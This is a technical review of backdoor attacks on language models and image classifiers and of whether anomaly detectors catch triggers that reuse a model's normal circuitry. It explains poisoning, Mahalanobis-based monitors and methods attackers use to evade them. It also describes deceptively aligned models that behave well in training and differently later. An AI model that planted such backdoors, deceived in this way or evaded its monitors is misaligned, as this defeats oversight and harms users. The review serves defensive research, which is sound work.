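# Backdoor triggers that share a model's ordinary representations, and whether anomaly detectors can still catch them

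## Backdoors and the detectors that look for anomalies

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted a harmless one in Gaperon-8B, a freely available English–French language model with eight billion parameters, so that other researchers could study it. In *Gaperon*, they report that the model normally continues an English passage in English, but continues in French 98.9 per cent of the time when the passage ends with a certain three-word Latin sequence. A user who never types those three words cannot tell from the model's answers that the backdoor exists.

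A hostile trainer could use the same construction to make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because testers would have to try the trigger by chance. Many defences therefore assume that a triggered input should look unusual, either in its text or in the numbers the network computes while processing it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags an input when it, or the network activity it causes, differs statistically from known normal cases.

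Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, gave a reason to doubt that this works. They found that the triggers in the Gaperon models act partly through components the models already use to set the output language. If planted backdoors run on a model's normal machinery, they wrote, "the out-of-distribution activations paradigm has a blind spot". They also suggested that defenders could monitor these shared components. They inferred the blind spot from experiments that measured which components matter. The inference also assumes that a trigger working through normal components leaves the network's internal state looking normal.

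### How a backdoor gets into a model

The usual route is poisoning. An attacker slips examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour into the training data, and the ordinary training procedure does the rest. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write this down for classifiers. With D_p for the set of poisoned examples and D_b for the benign ones, the poisoning rate is

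α = |D_p| / (|D_p| + |D_b|)

or, in words, the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the planted behaviour. The attacker wants two things from the result. On clean inputs the model should perform about as well as an unpoisoned one, and on triggered inputs the planted behaviour should appear with high probability (the attack success rate). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, add near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. When that figure is high, people seldom set off the backdoor by accident, and guesswork is a poor way to find it.

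Backdoor attacks on language models can succeed at far lower poisoning rates than those used to test defences on image classifiers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests defences on image classifiers at rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough, at every size, to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Such a corpus therefore contains very few poisoned examples for a defence that needs them to be numerous enough to stand out as a group.

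### What the defender holds

A company that trains its own model can search the training data, but a company that downloads a model or pays a contractor to train one may have only the weights, the parameters that training produced. In the worst case, the attacker trains the model, and the user can act only after training is finished.

Many detectors also require a trusted set of examples on which the defender is confident that the model behaves normally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues assume the defender has only the model's weights and such a set. They note that the defender must also be confident that the mechanism behind each output is normal, since a correct answer can have an abnormal cause. In practice, a trusted set will also be narrower than the range of inputs a model receives in use. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*,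 tested detectors under this gap by fitting them on easy questions and then using them to score hard ones that mentioned unfamiliar names.

Some detectors work offline, using a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs as well as the trusted set. Others work online and judge each input as it arrives. Offline detection tends to be easier, partly because triggered inputs in the same batch may resemble one another.

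### Layers, activations and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the three Latin words make nine tokens. Gaperon-8B keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token position and passes it through 32 layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer makes two additions to the list. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward sublayer (or MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input.

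In this model, each attention sublayer has 32 attention heads working in parallel, for a total of 1,024. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, uses those weights to gather information from them, and adds a vector to the residual stream at the current position. That vector depends on the input, so the same head can add quite different vectors for a French paragraph and a Latin trigger.

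Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Detectors often take activations from there.

### Four places to look for an anomaly

Checking the raw input for anomalies takes the least compute, because a filter can do it without running the model. Such a filter could flag a scrap of Latin at the end of an English paragraph. But it would also flag harmless Latin, such as school mottos and legal maxims, and it would be useless against a trigger that is an everyday topic.

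A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples instead. These examples share a trigger and a planted behaviour, so they may form their own cluster or add variation in a direction where clean data vary little. Such a search is impossible when only the weights are available.

The third place to look for anomalies is the model's activations at run time, and this is the one the blind-spot argument concerns. A latent-space detector runs the model on an input and scores the resulting activations by comparing them with those of the trusted set. The method is based on latent separability, the assumption that triggered and clean examples form distinguishable groups in activation space.

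Finally, a defender can look at what caused the output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, set out this aim in 2022 under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, the model may again predict a picture of a diamond, but this time because someone has tampered with the camera. The detector should flag this difference in cause even if the two predictions are identical, and without knowing beforehand what form the tampering will take. The model can process an innocent-looking input abnormally or a strange input normally.

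ARC proposed backdoors as a test problem because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms by construction, so researchers can check whether a method tells them apart. The method has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Auditing a model without any triggered input to examine is a separate task, which ARC expected to be far harder.

It is hard to define a "reason" in terms of weights and activations. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, and later work has used substitutes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, for example, use functional attribution. They shift the model's parameters slightly and test whether its loss on a new input changes together with its loss on trusted examples. Johnston and colleagues also call their work mechanistic anomaly detection, but several of their detectors are plain outlier scores on activations. The name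 therefore describes a goal, and a method with that name may still depend on latent separability.

### Scoring an activation

The commonest latent-space score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let **a** be the activation vector for a new input, **μ** the mean activation over the trusted set, and **Σ** the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and how they vary together. The score is

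d² = (**a** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**a** − **μ**)

d² measures how far a new activation is from the normal average, scaling the difference in each direction by how much normal activations vary in that direction. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, an input that differed from the average by 10 in only the first number would have d² = 10²/10² = 1, which is unremarkable, while one that differed by 5 in only the second would have d² = 5²/1² = 25. If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, ranking inputs by d² is the same as ranking them by how improbable their activations are.

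An attacker has an obvious way to evade this formula, since a trigger that moves activations along directions in which they already vary a lot will barely raise the score. The score also doesn't distinguish between causes of distance. For example, a tax question will score high against a trusted set of recipes even if the model has no backdoor.

**Σ** is hard to estimate. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,096 rows and columns, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a simpler matrix, and combine scores from eight layers. Johnston and colleagues also tried measuring distance only along the directions in which trusted activations vary most, which ignores any trigger signal in other directions.

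Three other scores recur in this literature:

- The local outlier factor compares how densely trusted activations crowd around a new activation with how densely they crowd around its nearest neighbours.
- An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild trusted activations, and the score is the error it makes in rebuilding a new one.
- Layer-by-layer topology, as in the method TED, tracks how an input's position among its trusted neighbours changes from one layer to the next.

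No single choice dominates: Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks.

### AUROC and the cost of false alarms

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that the detector gives a random triggered input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate triggered inputs as less anomalous than normal ones.

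AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a defender has to pick one. At that threshold, the defender cares about the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, and recall, which is the share of triggered inputs that do. The defender can, for instance, set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the trusted set exceeds it, then measure recall there. The false-positive rate will stay near 5 per cent in deployment only to the extent that normal inputs there resemble the trusted set.

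The defender's workload depends on how rare triggered inputs are, but AUROC and recall do not. In a hypothetical example, ten of a million inputs contain the trigger, and normal and triggered scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall | Triggered inputs caught, of 10 (average) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 5.0 | about 10,000 |
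| 0.95 | 0.1% | 22% | 2.2 | about 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 83% | 8.3 | about 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 58% | 5.8 | about 1,000 |

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 raises some 2,000 false alarms for every real catch. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but lose most of the catches. Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and the outcome depends on the extreme tail of the scores for clean inputs, which neither AUROC nor a small test set measures well. Lyons Keenan and colleagues evaluated their language-model detectors on 313 clean and 313 triggered inputs, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 alarms per million inputs.

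### Three meanings of entanglement

"Entanglement" is a convenient word for a trigger that is mixed up with a model's normal workings, but it covers three different things.

Component overlap means that the trigger acts through attention heads or neurons that also serve normal behaviour. The Latin sequence is an example. Lasnier and colleagues located the heads that matter for this trigger by activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another to measure its effect on the output. Some of those heads also matter for ordinary French.

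Representations overlap when triggered inputs produce activations close to those of normal inputs. An attacker who controls training can optimize for this overlap directly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a model to give a hostile reply when the prompt contains an odd tag. They also added a penalty to the training objective whenever a group of Mahalanobis detectors gave triggered inputs a high anomaly score, which pushed the triggered activations towards the normal ones.

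An ordinary trigger is a common feature of normal inputs. In another of their models, every prompt opened with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply if the biography described a software engineer. No word in such a prompt is unusual. But a sound trusted set for this model cannot include prompts from software engineers, because the model misbehaves on nearly all of them.

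None of the three implies another. The Latin sequence has component overlap but is not an ordinary trigger, since hardly any normal prompt ends that way. Component overlap also does not guarantee representation overlap, because a shared head can add an unfamiliar vector to the residual stream. Kulumba and colleagues found a hint of this in Gaperon-8B. Simple classifiers trained to tell French activations from English ones labelled the triggered activations English through much of the middle and later part of the network, even though the signal that would later produce French was already present. The triggered activations therefore differ from those of natural French, but this result does not show whether a detector fitted on normal English prompts would flag them as anomalous.

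The model with the penalty has the reverse combination of a conspicuous tag as its trigger and activations that look closer to normal. The penalty doesn't constrain which heads produce those activations. An ordinary trigger constrains only the input, so a network could use a few otherwise idle neurons to detect the phrase "software engineer" and, once they fired, produce activations far from those of any normal input.

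Showing that a detector misses a trigger is different from showing that the trigger shares the model's ordinary representations. On the model with the penalty, the four latent-space detectors that Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared had AUROCs from 0.365 to 0.910, so the same activations looked normal by one measure and clearly abnormal by another. A detector can also miss a trigger that has no overlap with ordinary representations, because it uses the wrong layer or has a poor estimate of **Σ**.

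The blind-spot argument claims that backdoors sharing components with a model's ordinary representations produce typical activations, and that detectors therefore miss their triggers. Each step needs its own evidence. The cleanest evidence would come from testing one detector, at one false-positive rate, on two backdoors that differ in a single kind of entanglement. Comparisons like this would show which kinds of entanglement weaken which detectors, and by how much.

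## The theoretical case that shared features hide a trigger

Lasnier and colleagues state the blind-spot argument in a few sentences. With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A latent-space detector flags an input only if the input's activations are atypical.
2. The trigger acts through components that the model already uses for normal behaviour.
3. Therefore, a triggered input produces typical activations.
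4. Therefore, the detector misses it.

Almost by definition, a latent-space detector responds only to atypical activations, and the patching experiments on the Gaperon models support the claim that the trigger shares components with the model's ordinary processing. But it does not follow from shared components that the activations are typical, and Lasnier and colleagues ran no detector that could have tested that inference.

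### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

Component overlap concerns which parts of a network are used, while typicality concerns the values those parts take together. A combination of values can be unusual even when each value is ordinary. For example, card payments in Paris and Tokyo may each be ordinary for a frequent traveller, but a bank that checked them separately would miss that they were made within ten minutes of each other.

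Suppose, as a made-up example, that a detector reads two coordinates of a bilingual model's activations. Coordinate c records the language of the context, and h is the output of an attention head that sets the output language. In both, 0 means English and 1 means French. Of the normal inputs, 90 per cent are English, at (c, h) = (0, 0), and 10 per cent are French, at (1, 1). Each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The trigger switches the head to French after an English context, so a triggered input lands at (0, 1). The trigger and ordinary French overlap completely in this head, since it produces the same value for both.

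At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no rule based on h alone can catch more than one triggered input in ten. French inputs produce the same values of h and make up a tenth of normal traffic, so any rule that flags a larger share of triggered inputs also flags too many French ones. The squared Mahalanobis distance on both coordinates does much better. For these numbers it works out as

d² = (h − c)² / 0.02 + (h + c − 0.2)² / 0.38

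where the denominators are the variances of the difference and the sum in normal traffic. The difference hardly varies, because c and h normally move together, so a gap between them counts heavily.

| Input (without noise) | (c, h) | d² from c alone | d² from h alone | d² from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal English | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Normal French | (1, 1) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Triggered | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 8.1 | 52 |

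A threshold of about 12 on the joint score flags 1 per cent of normal inputs and almost every triggered one. Triggered inputs have ordinary values on each coordinate but an unusual combination of the two.

Real activation vectors are much longer. Suppose the detector also reads 4,096 further coordinates, as many as Gaperon-8B has at each token position, and that these are independent, standard normal and unaffected by the trigger. They add about 4,096 to each score, but this amount varies between inputs with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90, while the trigger still adds only about 50. The AUROC falls to about 0.65, and at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent the detector catches about 4 per cent of triggered inputs. The mismatch between c and h is as large as before, but it is hard to distinguish from the variation in a sum of thousands of squared deviations. Sharing a head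 therefore does not necessarily erase the signal, but it can leave the signal too small for a score computed over the whole activation.

If the trigger in this example also pushed c to 1, the input would land among the normal French ones, and no rule on these two coordinates could separate them. The blind-spot argument depends on this representation overlap, which component overlap alone does not establish. If the trigger instead shifted many coordinates slightly, the shifts would add up, and a total shift about four times as large would bring the AUROC back to 0.95.

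Detection also depends on how the score is defined. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes a score for image classifiers that measures the distance to the nearest class mean. With separate means for English and French, the triggered point in the two-coordinate example scores 100, and the AUROC with all the extra coordinates is about 0.75. But the defender would have to know to group the inputs by language. Real activations also fit a Gaussian less well than these invented ones. *Mahalanobis++* reports false-positive rates of 58.2 per cent for one image model and 31.3 per cent for a similar one on the same benchmark, and attributes part of the problem to differences in the magnitude of the activation vectors.

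The swamping effect also occurs in real data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) used normal images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and anomalous images from the related collection CIFAR-10. The first 120 directions of activation space separated the two, but the remaining directions contributed so much to the total that the AUROC was only 0.75.

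*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes this failure from one in which normal and anomalous inputs have indistinguishable features, so that no choice of directions would help. Much of the error disappeared when an oracle picked the relevant directions, but the oracle used anomalous examples that a real defender would not have. Two practical refinements of the Mahalanobis score, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, brought little or no improvement on vision transformers. These experiments used unfamiliar images rather than backdoors, so they show only that the problem is real for this kind of score.

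A detector that checks components one at a time is easier to defeat. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example that Thomas Read found, in which every single component behaves familiarly. The model is a Boolean formula, a tree of AND and OR gates, that reads n input bits. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula agrees with it on every input except one, (1, 1, …, 1, 0), where it outputs 1 instead of 0. To do so, it passes a running value along a chain of gates:

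f* = (…((x₁ ∨ xₙx₂)x₂ ∨ xₙx₃)x₃ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁)xₙ₋₁

Here ∨ means OR, and bits written side by side are joined by AND. On a random input, every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs with probability at least 1/8. A monitor that checked each gate separately would therefore detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

The anomaly is again in the combination. When the last bit is 0, the running value stays at 1 only as long as every earlier bit has been 1. With 20 bits, it stays at 1 to the end in about one in 524,000 such inputs. A monitor that compared the running value with the last bit would detect this. Christiano and colleagues also show that rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor, because a logically equivalent version contains a part that is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs. A backdoor can therefore look typical or anomalous depending on how the function is written,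 even when its behaviour is the same.

### A trigger as one feature among others

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration with image classifiers, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these photographs were biased towards predicting "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The poisoned photographs were plausible, correctly labelled pictures of cats.

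They also describe a trigger that needs no poisoning. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else is enough to make a model classify it as "tennis ball". By most definitions the ball is a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. A detector may well flag hats on cats as rare, but it would then have to flag other rare features too, and rarity does not show which of them an attacker planted.

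Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that backdoor detection needs assumptions. They give a detector the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, and test whether it can tell if someone has replaced part of the set. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. This holds for any overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions, however small. With finitely many possible examples, detection is possible in principle, but for images the size of CIFAR-10's it would take at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples to reduce the error rate to 10 per cent.

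Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over a vast set, and the attacker draws poisoned inputs from a secret thousandth of it. Each poisoned input is ordinary on its own. The only clue is that poisoned inputs repeat slightly more often than clean ones would, but in a set this large repeats almost never occur.

Pichler and colleagues extend the result to the detection of individual triggered inputs, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a similar theorem for OOD detection in general. The theorems rule out a detector that works against every possible attack. As Pichler and colleagues acknowledge, this does not mean that a particular attack will succeed against a particular detector. A defender who knew the secret thousandth in the example could check for it directly.

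Every working defence therefore assumes something. Khaddaj and colleagues sort defences by their assumptions and give a way in which each can fail.

| Assumption | What the defence does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in activation space | Looks for outliers among the activations | The attacker designs the poison so that the two groups mix |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | Searches for triggers of that kind | The attacker uses another kind, such as a hat |
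| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Looks for examples that do not help | The attacker poisons images but keeps their labels correct |
| Features that many examples share are enough for good accuracy | Combines models so that a few examples cannot change the answer | Real data contain useful features that few examples share |

Only latent separability concerns activations. The other assumptions can hold or fail regardless of what a triggered input does inside the network.

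### Betting on the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. By a feature they mean any yes-or-no property of an input, such as the presence of cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with the feature, when exactly k training examples have it and the example under test is not among them. The output here is the classification margin, which measures how firmly the model prefers the labelled class. The strength of the feature is

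s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the output. A photograph of a rare breed of dog quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more photograph with grass in it changes little.

For a backdoor to be effective, g must rise steeply somewhere as poisoned examples are added. It must be low with none of them, or the model would already respond to the trigger, and high with all of them, or the attack would fail. A natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then pick out the planted one first. The owner of the data may disagree, since a detector that removes examples with a strong natural feature discards good training data.

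The detector has to measure strength without knowing what the feature is. For each attack, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, usually half of it. They then fitted a linear model that predicts a network's output on each example from the list of examples in that network's training subset. The linear model's weights show how much each example supports the others. Poisoned examples support one another strongly, so the detector looks for the group with the most mutual support. An exact search would take too long, so it runs a greedy search from many random starting points and scores each example based on how often it ends up in the chosen group.

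They tested this on eight attacks with poisoning rates from 1.5 to 10 per cent. The scores identified poisoned examples with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the training set (a fifth for one attack) and retraining disabled all eight backdoors. Accuracy on triggered images rose from between 11 and 76 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on triggered images for six of the attacks but left accuracy at 71 per cent for one of the others.

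Khaddaj and colleagues also tested the assumption by checking whether the strength of the true trigger singled out the poisoned examples. It did for seven of the eight attacks, with AUROCs of at least 0.97. For the eighth, which put wrong labels on 5 per cent of the images, the AUROC was 0.61. A random half of that training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the models to learn the trigger so well that adding more made no difference, so its measured strength was essentially zero. When they used random subsets of 30 per cent, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

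This failure shows a gap in the method's justification. A curve that climbs from low to high must be steep somewhere, but the method measures the slope only near one point, set by the subset size. A defender who does not know how many examples are poisoned cannot be sure of choosing the right size. The method is also impractical for a language model with billions of parameters, which nobody could train 100,000 times.

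Khaddaj and colleagues study the training data, whereas the blind-spot argument concerns the activations of a finished model at run time. A trigger can be ordinary in one and unusual in the other. A hat may be an unremarkable feature of the training set and still produce odd activations on a photograph of a horse, because signs of a horse and a hat accompany the answer "cat". Conversely, a trigger that stands out in the training data could produce activations like those of a normal input. The hat example therefore supports the claim that defenders need assumptions, but it provides no evidence that shared features make run-time activations typical.

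### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues do study detection at run time. They define a game on a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* by drawing an input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
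4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which.

The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from the distribution. The trigger is itself a random normal input, so a filter on the raw text or image would be useless, and any evidence has to come from the function.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ. Either function could then be the original, so the defender could not tell which one was backdoored. The trigger must also be chosen after f. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could start with a function that already had an oddity at x* and create f* by removing it.

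Real attackers choose their triggers, so the guarantees apply most naturally to ways of planting a backdoor that would work for almost any trigger. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC doubts that defences relying on a random trigger would carry over to deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned model's own reasoning, not chance, determines when it stops behaving as it did in training. Such a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later.

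Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with near certainty if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it governs how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class.

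The defender's winning strategy is to train a new function on a sample of the suspect function's outputs. The sample is small enough that it probably misses the few inputs on which f and f* disagree, so the new function resembles the original. The defender repeats this several times, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's output on the given input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the constants in the proof put the defender's chance of error at about 1.5 per cent. If the backdoor affects one input in ten thousand, the proof gives no guarantee.

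According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, the worst-case guarantee would therefore cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in eight billion. Learning usually works much better than such bounds suggest, as ARC notes, so the defence might too. But a common trigger, such as the user's profession, falls far outside the guarantee because it appears too often, whichever heads or neurons it uses.

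A defender with limited time can use the same strategy whenever there is a fast way to learn functions in the class. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow an even faster defence. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them must involve a leaf at the end of a long path. The defender can therefore check the length of the given input's path, without learning a function or trying another input.

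Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than chance against every backdoor in polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker modifies the key so that it gives the correct output everywhere else but reveals nothing about the output at the trigger. The attacker then inserts a wrong output for the trigger and scrambles the program so that its structure doesn't reveal the change. The defender can read the whole program and still cannot tell whether the output at the trigger is correct.

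The proof depends on this deliberate scrambling and does not require the trigger to share features with normal inputs. It shows that some circuits defeat every fast defender, but not that training produces such circuits. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, but finds it more plausible that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense, as most already are. Someone with the secret key could easily detect the trigger, and ARC suggests that records of the training process might similarly help a defender. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that cryptography can also hide a backdoor from a defender who inspects the model without a triggered input.

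An attacker who poisons the training data has less freedom than one who writes the model's function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who convey the rule for recognizing triggers only through the labels of the training examples, so the model has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

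Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models separated triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and a defender trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker and the defender both stayed at chance, although the models had memorized much of their training data.

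The result helps only a defender who has examples of triggered inputs, and a trusted set contains none. Kaneko also tried to get such examples from the backdoored model using Piccolo, which searches for text likely to set off a backdoor. The trigger rule in this experiment required up to ten particular strings to appear together. With up to eight strings, the defender could learn the rule, though it usually took more examples than with exact labels. With ten, most runs failed to learn it within the limit of 10,000 examples, which Kaneko attributes to the difficulty of finding good examples rather than of learning from them.

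## Evidence from image classifiers

For several years, experiments on image classifiers seemed to support the assumption of latent separability. With many kinds of backdoor, the last layers of the trained network usually grouped the poisoned images apart from the clean images of the target class, which is the class that the trigger makes the model choose. Two defences from 2018 relied on this separation to find poisoned examples in a training set. Their success is only indirect evidence about whether a detector can catch a triggered input at run time.

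### Clustering and spectral signatures

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues started from a difference in causes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, consider a classifier that labels stop signs as speed limits when they carry a sticker. It recognizes a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it responds to the features of a stop sign and a sticker when it gives the poisoned image the same label. Their method looks for this difference in four steps:

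1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, and group them by the class that the network predicts.
3. Compress each group's activations to ten dimensions and split them into two clusters.
4. Train a new network without a suspect cluster and let it classify the examples in that cluster. Clean examples mostly keep their label, while poisoned ones mostly return to the class they came from.

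On handwritten digits with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97 per cent accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6 per cent accurate, so training had created a separation that was barely visible in the images.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used variance instead of clusters. A small group of poisoned examples with its own mean adds variance along the line that joins the two means. For each label, their method finds the direction **v** in which the activations vary most and gives an example with activations **r** the score

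τ = ((**r** − **r̄**) · **v**)²

where **r̄** is the average for that label. It removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. If ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the method works whenever the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε. At a share of 10 per cent, the means must be 7.7σ apart, and at 1 per cent 24σ. The method may succeed at smaller distances, but the guarantee weakens quickly as poisoned examples become rarer.

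The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 clean images of the target class. In many runs the method removed every poisoned image. In the least successful reported run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 2 per cent. The same calculation failed on raw pixels.

Part of the separation between poisoned and clean images may have little to do with the trigger. A poisoned image of a car labelled "cat" is still an image of a car, and Chen and colleagues found that poisoned digits lay close to clean digits of the class they came from. This helps a method that compares the poisoned car only with clean cats, but it would not help a run-time detector that compares it with all normal images, which include cars.

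### Why the groups separate

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested six published attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images, or 0.3 per cent of the training set. In all six, poisoned and clean images of the target class formed visibly separate clusters. One attack poisons images without changing their labels, so the separation is unlikely to come only from leftover features of another class.

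Detection varied widely. Even when poisoned and clean images form separate clusters, a detector designed to exploit that separation can miss the poisoned ones. SPECTRE, a later method that uses robust statistics, removed 96 to 100 per cent of the poisoned images in every attack, along with 0.2 per cent of the clean ones. Spectral signatures removed 54 to 98 per cent of the poisoned images. Activation clustering found all of them in one attack, about a third in each of three others and none in the remaining two.

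Qi and colleagues offer two complementary explanations for the separation, which they describe as heuristic:

- The trigger signal may be excessively strong. To classify a car as a cat, the network has to override everything in the image that indicates a car. It learns a response to the trigger that outweighs all the other features, and this response appears only in triggered images.
- The network may learn a shortcut, a separate rule that goes from trigger to target class without using the ordinary content of the image. It has then learned two nearly unrelated tasks and has no reason to represent their examples alike.

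Both explanations predict that the separation will shrink when a network has to learn the trigger and ordinary features together. Later experiments, including some by Qi and colleagues, showed that separation is not inevitable. Qi and colleagues still found a difference, though a much smaller one, when they fitted the best dividing plane between poisoned and clean images. Fitting that plane required knowing which images were poisoned, and a defender without this knowledge might not find the same direction. The remaining difference therefore shows that detection is possible in principle, but not that an existing detector would succeed.

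### Tangled features at low poisoning rates

The poisoning rate also seems to affect how far the two groups separate. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) came to this view in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* after attempts to repair backdoored models failed. They planted four kinds of backdoor in a ResNet-18, a common image network, by poisoning from 0.5 to 20 per cent of CIFAR-10. They then tried to remove each backdoor by training further on clean images, using linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning. Linear probing retrains only the final layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, while fine-tuning updates the whole network.

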